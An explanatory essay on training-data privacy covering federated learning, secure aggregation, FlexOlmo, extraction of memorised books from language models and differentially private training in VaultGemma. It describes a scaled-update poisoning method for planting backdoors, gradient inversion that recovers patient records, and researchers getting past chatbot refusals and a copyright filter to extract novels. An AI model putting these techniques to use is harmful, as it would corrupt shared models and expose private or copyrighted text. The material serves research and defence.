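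The agencies also advise that an AI system's output should generally be classified at the same level as its input data. If the same rule applied to training data, a model trained on confidential hospital records would itself be confidential and would need protecting too.

### One round of federated learning

One way to avoid leaks from copies of data is federated learning, in which the data stay with their holders, who send only model updates. McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the method in 2016, mainly for data on people's phones. The joint guidance lists it among techniques for protecting privacy, with a warning about the computing required.

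Suppose three hospitals want to train a model together. A round goes like this:

1. A central server sends each hospital the current parameters, θ.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a few steps.
3. Hospital *k* subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends back the difference, Δ<sub>k</sub>.
4. The server averages the differences, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and adds the result to θ.

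If hospital *k* has *n*<sub>k</sub> of the *n* records, the last step is:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub>/*n*) Δ<sub>k</sub>

If the hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and their training changes one parameter by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.05, the server changes it by 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.02. The server does the same for every other parameter, and then the next round begins.

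This requires a lot of data transfer and hardware for very large models. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter, a full update would be 3.2 terabytes per holder per round. Compression can reduce that, but each holder would still need enough hardware to train the model.

### How an update can reveal a record

The records never leave the hospital, but the updates are computed from them, and in a simple case the server can recover a patient's measurements exactly. Suppose the model multiplies the measurements *x* by weights *w* and adds a constant *b* to give the output *z* = *w* · *x* + *b*. If *s* is how steeply the loss rises with *z*, the gradient for the weights is *sx* and the gradient for the constant is *s*. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives *x*.

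If a 54-year-old patient has a heart rate of 171 and *s* is 0.3, the hospital's gradients are 16.2, 51.3 and 0.3. The server divides the first two by the third and gets back 54 and 171.

Most models are more complicated than this, and an update usually mixes many records. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han showed that an attacker can still recover the data by searching for it. The attacker starts with random data, computes the gradient it would produce, and keeps adjusting the data to bring that gradient closer to the real one. For small batches, they recovered pictures almost pixel for pixel and text token by token. Larger batches and more training steps between updates make recovery harder, but neither is guaranteed to prevent it.

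### Adding updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the total of the updates without access to any single one. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a practical version in 2017. Each pair of holders agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for every parameter. One holder adds the masks to their update and the other subtracts them, so the masks cancel in the total.

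In this example, the updates are whole numbers and everyone keeps only the last three digits. A and B share the mask 400, A and C share 150, and B and C share 700.

| Holder | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +400 +150 | 570 |
| B | 35 | −400 +700 | 335 |
| C | 10 | −150 −700 | 160 |
| Total | 65 | 0 | 1,065, kept as 065 |

The server gets the correct total of 65, but each number it receives looks random. If a phone loses its connection partway through, its masks no longer cancel. The phones therefore give one another pieces of their secrets in advance, so that enough of the phones together can reconstruct the missing masks. In the largest case Bonawitz and colleagues calculated, with about 16,000 users and 17 million numbers each, the protocol nearly doubled the data each user had to send.

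The protection depends on having enough honest participants. If A and B work together, they can subtract their own updates from the total and find C's. The finished model can also memorise records, however well the holders hid their updates.

Masking also hides poison. Suppose an attacker is one of 100 equally weighted holders and wants the model to have the parameters θ*. The attacker sends

Δ = 100(θ* − θ)

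and the average moves the model almost all the way there if the honest updates are small. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this trick to plant a backdoor that worked perfectly after a single round with a single attacker. A server that could see the updates would notice one that was far larger than the others. With secure aggregation, they all look like random numbers.

A server that sees each update can also use a safer average, such as the median. If C had sent 10,000 in the example, the mean of the three updates would have jumped from about 22 to 3,352, while the median would only have gone from 20 to 35. A server that sees only the total can't calculate a median. More elaborate cryptography can compute one while keeping the updates hidden, but it takes much more computation, which is part of the reason secrecy and checking conflict.

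A less demanding compromise is for each holder to prove cryptographically that their update is below a maximum size *C*, without revealing the update. With *n* equally weighted holders, one attacker can move the average by at most *C*/*n* per round. That stops the hundredfold update, but an attacker can still push in the same direction round after round. The planted documents in the 250-document experiment had no special weight either, yet they were enough to create a backdoor.

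### FlexOlmo and modules that holders can withdraw

FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, avoids repeated exchanges of updates. It is a mixture of experts, a model with several alternative blocks of parameters and a router that chooses which blocks process each token. One set of blocks comes from a model trained on public data. Each data holder downloads this model, freezes it, and trains a new set of blocks beside it on private data. The holder then shares the new blocks, called a module, and keeps the data.

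Modules trained separately would normally work badly together, so every holder trains against the same frozen model, which gives the modules a common reference point. Each module has a list of numbers, *r*<sub>k</sub>, that represents the kind of text it suits. For a token that the model represents internally as *x*, the router scores module *k* by *r*<sub>k</sub> · *x* and uses the modules with the highest scores. The operator can withdraw a module without retraining by deleting its blocks and its *r*<sub>k</sub>.

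Shi and colleagues combined the public model with modules for seven kinds of text, including news, code and Reddit posts. The largest version had 37 billion parameters. Across 31 tests, adding the modules raised the public model's scores by an average of 41% in relative terms, equivalent to a score of 40 rising to about 56. The combined model also did better than a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data at once with the same amount of computing.

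These results are strong, but the researchers assembled the seven datasets themselves as stand-ins. The experiment therefore shows that separately trained modules can work together, but it did not test whether competing publishers or hospitals would contribute them.

Sharing a module also puts private text at greater risk than sending a masked update, because whoever receives the module can examine it for as long as they like and try to extract the text. Shi and colleagues suggest that holders worried about this train their modules with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the trained model. Access to the modules also helps the operator check for poisoning, since it can test each one separately and remove any that look suspicious, though it may miss a backdoor if it doesn't know the trigger.

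Withdrawal gives holders more control than most training methods do, but it only works if the operator cooperates. Someone who has downloaded the combined model can keep using a withdrawn module. Withdrawal also removes the whole module, so a patient who wants one record taken out of a hospital's module still depends on the hospital to retrain it. A holder also needs enough text and computing power to train a useful module, and while a large newspaper might have both, the running club with its race reports does not.

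## Books recovered from language models

A data holder in FlexOlmo shares a module but keeps the text used to train it. Most developers similarly keep their whole dataset and release only the finished model or access to it. They often add software that blocks output copied from the training text. This keeps the data secret if the model's parameters contain no copies of it, or if the software catches every copy. Researchers have tested both conditions mainly with novels, which aren't secret, because they can compare the output with the original.

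### Why models memorise text

If the same passage appears many times in pretraining, each update on it raises the probabilities of the same tokens in the same order. Eventually the model can correctly predict nearly every next token in the passage.

According to *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026), repetition is the strongest influence on memorisation, and larger models generally memorise more. Removing duplicate pages reduces memorisation, but thousands of otherwise different pages may still quote the same popular novel. Developers also repeat some pages on purpose, as Olmo 3's developers did with the highest-scoring ones.

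Models can also memorise something that appears in only one document. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on invented job applications, each containing the applicant's portal number. The number followed from other details in the application by a rule that the text never stated. When the rule was simple, the models learned it and memorised almost none of the numbers, but when it was too hard to learn, they memorised each applicant's number because that was the only way to reduce the loss. Stopping the training when the models did best on new examples removed much but not all of the memorisation.

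The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that an accurate learner can't avoid memorization when many kinds of example occur only once. Suppose a program learns to name birds from 10,000 labelled photos, and 1,000 rare species each make up one in 10,000 of all photos. Each of these species will have one training photo on average, but by chance about 368 will have exactly one, 368 will have none, and 264 will have two or more.

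Photos of other birds don't tell the program what the species in a lone photo is called, so it has to memorise that label. If it doesn't, it will misname nearly every future photo of those 368 species, which make up 368/10,000, or about 3.7%, of all future photos. If it does, it can at least recognise new photos that resemble the old ones. Feldman's result has roughly this form, where τ is how common a kind of example is, on average, if it appeared once in training:

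Error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of lone examples the program gets wrong)

Here τ is 1/10,000. Some lone photos show a bird so rare that nobody will photograph it again, and memorising those gains nothing. But the program can't distinguish these from the rest, so the most accurate policy is to memorise every lone photo.

This is a good reason to expect some memorisation in any accurate model, including memorisation of facts about individual people. Repetition in the training data is a more likely reason for a model to store a whole novel word for word, since predicting other text rarely requires that.

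### How researchers measure extraction

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text, some with people's contact details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT in 2023.

The standard test, which Sinha and colleagues used on VaultGemma, prompts the model with 50 tokens from the training text and requires it to reproduce the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words. Shorter matches are weaker evidence of memorization because a good model can often predict how an ordinary sentence continues.

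Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model correctly guesses text it hasn't memorised. They tested OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, on Wikipedia passages. When the model continued a passage for 10 tokens, it matched the original for 7.5% of passages in its training data and about 1.8% of passages from articles dated after its training. It can't have memorised the later articles, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

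The standard test uses the most probable token at each step, so each passage either passes or fails. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, and the same prompt can produce different answers. A newer measure therefore gives the probability *p* of the exact continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*p* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>50</sub>

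Even if every token has a probability of 90%, *p* is only about 0.5%. A much higher value means the model gives nearly every token a probability close to 100%, which is rare for text it has not memorised.

The standard test for memorisation and the probability of extraction can give different results. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When one of Meta's Llama models chose the most probable token each time, it produced a slightly altered version of the passage, so the passage did not count as memorised under the standard test. Yet the model had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact passage, or about one attempt in seven.

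The chance of getting a passage at least once in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a passage on each attempt, its chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. With about 300 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. One person might not try that many times, but hundreds of people could send the same prompt to a popular chatbot.

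### Two hundred books in open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half the books at random. The rest included popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

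For each book, the researchers took a passage of 100 tokens and calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half when given the first. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Finally, they measured how much of the book was covered by second halves whose probability was above a chosen threshold.

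Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
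| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Across random passages from the whole collection, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6%, but it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. A low average rate reported by a developer may therefore be accurate for most of the data but greatly understate how much of one author's book the model has memorised.

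These figures come from short pieces, each following 50 tokens of the real book. To see whether the pieces would join up, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and the chapter headings, and had it continue from its own output. It produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences were mostly in formatting and spelling. *Harry Potter* is an extreme case. When *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) repeated the procedure with the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it recovered no memorised text.

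To check that their method doesn't find memorisation where there can't be any, the researchers also tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached the 0.1% probability they required. In one of the books, no other passage reached even a trillionth of that probability.

Another check used Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one book, the model could reproduce only famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. These checks make the positive results convincing. They also show that leaving a book out of the dataset doesn't keep out all of its text, since other pages may quote the same lines.

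Blocking copied output doesn't help with these models, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model without a filter. Llama 3.1 70B was downloaded about 105,000 times from Hugging Face in May 2025 alone.

### Four commercial systems

Commercial developers keep their models on their own machines, so they can train the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filter their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested these protections in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) by trying to recover 13 books from four systems in August and September 2025. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily.

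They gave each system a short piece from the start of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the answer roughly matched the next words, they kept asking for more. They then counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* varied enormously:

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
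|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request directly. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got around their safeguards. A copyright filter cut off early Gemini runs partway through, but the researchers got around that too.

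Most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less. The main exceptions came from Claude, which also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok was about 3,700.

The researchers caution against using these figures to rank the systems, because they adjusted the settings separately for each one, mostly report the best run they found, and tested few books. They also tested a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of the systems could continue it. Memorisation therefore explains the long matches much better than lucky guessing does.

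All four models are now out of date. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by late November 2025. When Ahmed and colleagues checked again in December, their procedure still worked on some of the systems. No comparable tests of the models' replacements appear to have been published, so it is unclear whether it is any harder to extract books from today's systems.

Ahmed and colleagues, quoting the 2025 study of open-weight models, note that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". That is less comforting for private text, which nobody can buy or borrow. Unlike the GPT-2 attack, though, this procedure requires knowing how the text begins, and a stranger who wants a private document usually doesn't know that.

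### Copies that differ by a few characters

Filtering a model's output changes what users can see but not the model's parameters. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) similarly argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that memorisation happens during training, while the design of the whole system determines whether a user ever sees the text. They also argue that a model that has memorised a text is itself a copy of it under copyright law, a question that courts have begun to consider.

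The simplest filter compares each output with the training text and blocks any exact match above a certain length. This would stop the model from repeating the running club's race report word for word, but not from telling a stranger, in different words, that the named runner collapsed with a heart problem. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match and found that models could still output memorised text in slightly altered form.

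In their 2026 work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how common such altered copies are. They counted a 50-token continuation as nearly exact if at most five insertions, deletions or substitutions of tokens would turn it into the original. Calculating the total probability of all such versions is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token passage differ from it in at most two places.

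The method considers only likely continuations. At each step, it extends 20 partial continuations and keeps the 20 most probable results. It then adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that are close enough to the original. It can miss some versions, so the true total may be higher. The calculation takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts, whereas reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% from random attempts takes about 100,000.

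The share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when copies with small changes also counted. For the largest Llama 2 model, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* passed the 0.1% threshold only when these near-exact versions were included. The exact text of 1,289 of these passages had no chance of appearing under the researchers' settings, so an exact-match test would have recorded no risk. The combined probability of the near-exact versions averaged 8.6% across the 1,606 passages and reached 86.3% for one. Many of the changes were trivial, such as a different space beside a dash.

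A better filter could ignore spacing and punctuation and block anything sufficiently similar to the training text. But looser matching also blocks more legitimate answers, such as short quotations and standard legal wording. Perceptual hashes for pictures have the same problem.

Copying appears to be very rare in ordinary use. Rijo summarises evidence that OpenAI, Microsoft and several news publishers filed in a copyright case in September 2026. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text, about one in 830,000 conversations. The publishers' own experts reported similar or lower rates.

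The publishers' experts tried to extract articles with more than 250 million prompts, using models and settings that were not all available to the public. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each. These figures suggest that the protections work well against accidental copying of news articles. The protections may still fail against someone who picks a heavily memorised text and keeps trying, as the *Harry Potter* results show.

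### Memorised text that a test does not recover

A failed extraction may only mean that the researchers used the wrong prompt. GPT-4.1 usually refused to continue at the end of a book's first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, which showed that the model had also memorised later parts of the books that the first procedure never reached.

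Longer prompts can also make more of a book extractable. In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Longer prompts did not have this effect on every book. They also did not make text extractable from a book published after training, so the extra context was bringing out memorised text rather than helping the model guess.

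Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues distinguish what a model has memorised from what someone could realistically extract. To test which passages of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised, they took a book Brown published after the model's training and removed its quotations from older sources. They found the highest probability the model gave to any remaining passage, and counted passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with a higher probability as memorised, since Brown's style and the general predictability of the text can't easily explain them.

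By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages with a 95% chance of being produced word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other memorised passages had probabilities near 10<sup>−21</sup>. For the same chance of getting one of those, someone would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

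A passage like that stays secret from someone who only repeats the same prompt, but it might be extracted with a longer prompt, or by someone who has the model's parameters and can search for likely continuations instead of relying on chance. An author who wants the book removed from the model also has reason to care about the whole 68.5%, whether or not anyone can extract it.

Fine-tuning can also bring out memorised text that ordinary prompts don't, but researchers disagree about how much. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported recovering up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid because it is based on matches of only five words, pooled from generated text about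 100 times as long as the book. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages, which could give away some of the wording.

Cooper co-wrote the studies by Ahmed and colleagues and by both Cooper teams, so this assessment is not neutral. The objection is still strong, because even 10-token matches produced many false positives in the Wikipedia test, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did not test books that the models could not have seen. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are genuine extraction, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more memorised text in leading models.

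## VaultGemma and what differential privacy guarantees

Filters and refusals can only hide text that a model has already memorised. Differential privacy, which Shi and colleagues suggested for FlexOlmo's modules, limits how much each piece of data can affect the model during training. The limit is proved mathematically rather than inferred from tests, so it also holds against extraction methods that nobody has invented yet.

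In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it had trained with differential privacy from the start. It is the best available case for judging how useful the privacy guarantee is and what drawbacks it has.

### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one unit of data, such as one document. A training method *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set *S* of possible finished models:

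Pr[*A*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*A*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

*A*(*D*) is the model trained on *D*. Private training adds random noise, so the same data can produce many different models, and the formula compares how likely they are. *S* can be any group of models, for example all those that name the runner when asked who collapsed at the club's race.

ε (epsilon) limits how much one unit of data can change the probability of ending up with a model in that group. If ε and δ are both 0, the unit makes no difference at all. If ε is 2, it can multiply the probability by at most *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases where the ratio goes above that.

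The developer chooses the privacy unit, which can be a text sequence, a document or a person. This choice determines what the guarantee protects.

A simple survey can satisfy the same definition. Suppose a running club asks its members whether they have a heart condition. Each member secretly draws a random number that gives them an 88% chance of having to answer truthfully and a 12% chance of having to give the opposite answer. A "yes" is then about seven times as likely from someone with the condition as from someone without it, so the survey has an ε of about 2 and a δ of 0. No single answer proves whether a member has the condition, but with enough answers the club can still estimate how common it is.

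### How private training works

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) adapted the ordinary training update to meet this definition. Each update now goes like this:

1. The program samples a batch. In the standard version, every example has the same small chance of being in it, independently of the others.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example and clips it, which means shrinking it to a maximum length *C* if it is longer.
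3. It averages the clipped gradients.
4. It adds random noise to the average, in proportion to *C*, and moves the parameters.
5. It adds the privacy cost of this update to a running total.

If *B* is the batch size, *g*<sub>i</sub> the gradient of example *i*, and ξ a list of random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ*C*, the update is:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − (η/*B*) × (Σ clip(*g*<sub>i</sub>) + ξ)

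With *C* = 1, for example, clipping turns the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, into (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and the same direction.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, explains that clipping each example's gradient before averaging limits what any example can contribute, and that adding noise in proportion to that limit then masks the contribution. Many developers clip gradients for other reasons, but they usually do it after averaging, which isn't enough for differential privacy because one extreme example could still dominate the average. Computing a separate gradient for each example is the slowest part of private training.

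The accounting step is where most of the mathematics is. For any result of training, the privacy loss *L* is the natural logarithm of how much more likely that result is with the unit of data than without it. Losses from successive updates add up. Adding the worst case for each of VaultGemma's 100,000 updates would give a uselessly large total, but the worst cases rarely coincide, so the accounting program works out the probability distribution of the total instead. The method has a given ε and δ if the following holds, both for adding the unit and for removing it:

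average of max(0, 1 − *e*<sup>ε−*L*</sup>) ≤ δ

Random sampling greatly lowers the total. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens would make about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each batch contained about 518,000 of them. A given sequence would therefore be in about one batch in 24,500, or four in the whole run, and an observer wouldn't know which four.

The privacy guarantee holds only if the program samples data the way the accounting assumes. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) points out that the type of sampling can significantly change the guarantee. Google first loaded its data in uniform batches, then switched to independent sampling. Independent sampling produces batches of different sizes, which are awkward for the hardware, so Google padded the small ones and trimmed the large ones.

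### Why private training needs huge batches

The noise on each parameter is small, but a billion parameters all receive some. VaultGemma's σ was 0.614, so the noise as a whole had a length of about 0.614 × √10<sup>9</sup>, or 19,400 times *C*. Dividing by the batch size shrinks it. With a batch of 1,000 sequences, the noise would still be 19 times as long as the longest possible average gradient, and the update would be almost entirely random. With 518,000 sequences, it is under 4% of that maximum. (Real average gradients are much shorter than the maximum, because different examples pull in different directions, so the noise still does damage.)

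This is why Google's main advice in its announcement of *VaultGemma* is to train a much smaller model on much larger batches than usual. Google also says that accepting a larger ε brings diminishing returns without more computing power or data. To make such large batches practical, it limited sequences to 1,024 tokens and used 2,048 processors.

### What ε = 2 means

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. One way to interpret these numbers is through membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Leaving δ aside, an observer's odds can change by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>:

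odds after seeing the model ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × odds before

Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that Google used a particular sequence has odds of 1 to 99. However they study the model, they can raise those odds to at most 7.4 to 99, or about 7%. Someone who starts at 50% can reach at most 88%.

Recovering the text itself is a different problem, and Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, proved how far the guarantee covers it. Let κ be the chance that someone could guess the secret without the model, in however many guesses they get. Then, however cleverly they prompt the model:

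chance of extraction ≤ δ + *e*<sup>ε</sup>κ

A random nine-digit number has a κ of one in a billion for a single guess, and VaultGemma could raise that to about 7.5 in a billion. A long passage from a novel is even harder to guess, so the guarantee protects it very well. But if a stranger knows that a runner collapsed and can think of ten equally likely causes, VaultGemma could raise their chance of naming the right one from 10% to 74%. That is the most the theorem allows, and there is no evidence that VaultGemma comes close to it. Still, ε = 2 protects passwords much better than medical facts, which often come from a short list.

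A method that published each sequence in full with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition of differential privacy. At VaultGemma's δ, it would publish one or two of the 12.7 billion sequences. The noise in private training doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, and the same training run also satisfies the definition with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε.

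Google also tested the finished model with the 50-token method that researchers use on books. *VaultGemma* reports that about a million samples of training text produced no exact copies and none within 10% of the original. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount. The result is encouraging, but the true rate could still be up to about three per million, or some 38,000 sequences in the whole dataset.

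Tests can also miss memorised text. Che and colleagues showed this with billion-parameter models that output a planted text in response to one special prompt but passed the standard audits. The theorem covers such prompts too, but people who download VaultGemma have to trust that Google trained it as described.

### The cost in accuracy

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, and with a version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. These are four of the tests, scored as percentages:

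| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-E (easier school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 1B also benefits from a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between them.

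The loss is very uneven. VaultGemma scores only three points lower on social situations but loses nearly three quarters of the score on general knowledge. This is probably because ordinary social behaviour appears in a vast number of sequences, while the answer to a trivia question may appear in only a few. Private training suppresses rare facts whether they are ones someone wants to keep private, such as the runner's heart problem, or ones worth knowing, such as the date of an obscure treaty.

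Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models tend to replace such facts with false statements, which is worse than leaving them out. They had models write encyclopedia articles from a title, used another model to split each article into small claims, and checked the claims against the real Wikipedia page. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct on average, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%.

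GPT-2, whose training ended before any of those Wikipedia articles existed, scored 39.1% on the same science topics. VaultGemma did no better, even though it had probably trained on the articles.

A weak model makes more mistakes whatever the cause, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of privacy. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence. Ramesh and colleagues took one model, GPT-J 6B, and fine-tuned it on the same 20,355 Wikipedia articles with different amounts of noise:

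| Training | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

With ε = 8, the model learned nothing measurable about the AI topics. The differences are small, and the one between ordinary training and ε = 16 on AI topics wasn't statistically significant, but human judges saw the same pattern. The private models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary ones, so a developer who relied on perplexity would have missed the problem.

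The researchers attribute this to private training making the model spread probability more evenly across possible next tokens, including wrong ones. Topics that GPT-J had already learned in pretraining were largely unaffected, so private fine-tuning seems to hinder new learning rather than erase old knowledge.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and varied how often each one appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass over 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 it didn't learn the facts even with 60.

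These thresholds can't be right for VaultGemma, which has a much stricter ε and still answers some trivia questions. The invented facts made up only 580 examples per pass, far too few to average out the noise the way VaultGemma's batches did. The experiment is better evidence that repetition matters than of how much repetition a large model needs. Ramesh and colleagues also didn't train the models to admit uncertainty, which might turn some of the false claims into "I don't know".

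No developer appears to have released a larger language model with private pretraining since VaultGemma, which Ramesh and colleagues were still using in September 2026. Kimi's K3 has 2,800 times as many parameters as VaultGemma. Much of the recent work applies differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which takes far less computation. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning a model that completes programmers' code, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents tools for companies that fine-tune Gemma models on their own data. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Google's VaultGemma team warned that the underlying model may have memorised private details during pretraining, and that private fine-tuning doesn't remove them.

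### A fact that appears in several sequences

VaultGemma's privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. Google packed short documents together and split long ones, so a short race report might share a sequence with a recipe, while a 5,000-word interview would fill six or seven sequences. Google also deliberately repeated text from its better sources. Most documents appeared fewer than three times, but some up to seven, and each copy counts as a separate unit.

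The guarantee gets weaker with every copy. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, gives the standard bound for a group of *k* units. If a method is (ε, δ)-private for one unit, then for the group it is private with:

ε<sub>group</sub> = *k*ε and δ<sub>group</sub> = *ke*<sup>*k*ε</sup>δ

For VaultGemma, this gives the following limits. The last column shows how far an observer who started at 1% could rise, ignoring δ.

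| Copies | ε | Factor *e*<sup>ε</sup> | δ | 1% can become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 80% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.0009 | 99.99% |

With seven copies, the bound no longer prevents an observer from becoming practically certain that the text was in the dataset, and it gives almost no protection to text that can be guessed. It still protects a long random password. Nobody could guess one even with odds 1.2 million times better, so by the formula from Che and colleagues, the chance of extracting it stays at about δ, or one in a thousand.

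These figures are upper limits, and the real leakage is probably lower. The accounting assumes that an observer sees the model after every update, but Google released only the final version, although Ganesh suspects that this makes little difference to the worst case. Ganesh also shows that the standard bound is loose for this kind of training. In his examples, which used settings from image recognition, ε grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies when δ was held fixed. If VaultGemma behaves the same way, seven copies would still mean an ε of around 14, but without the large increase in δ.

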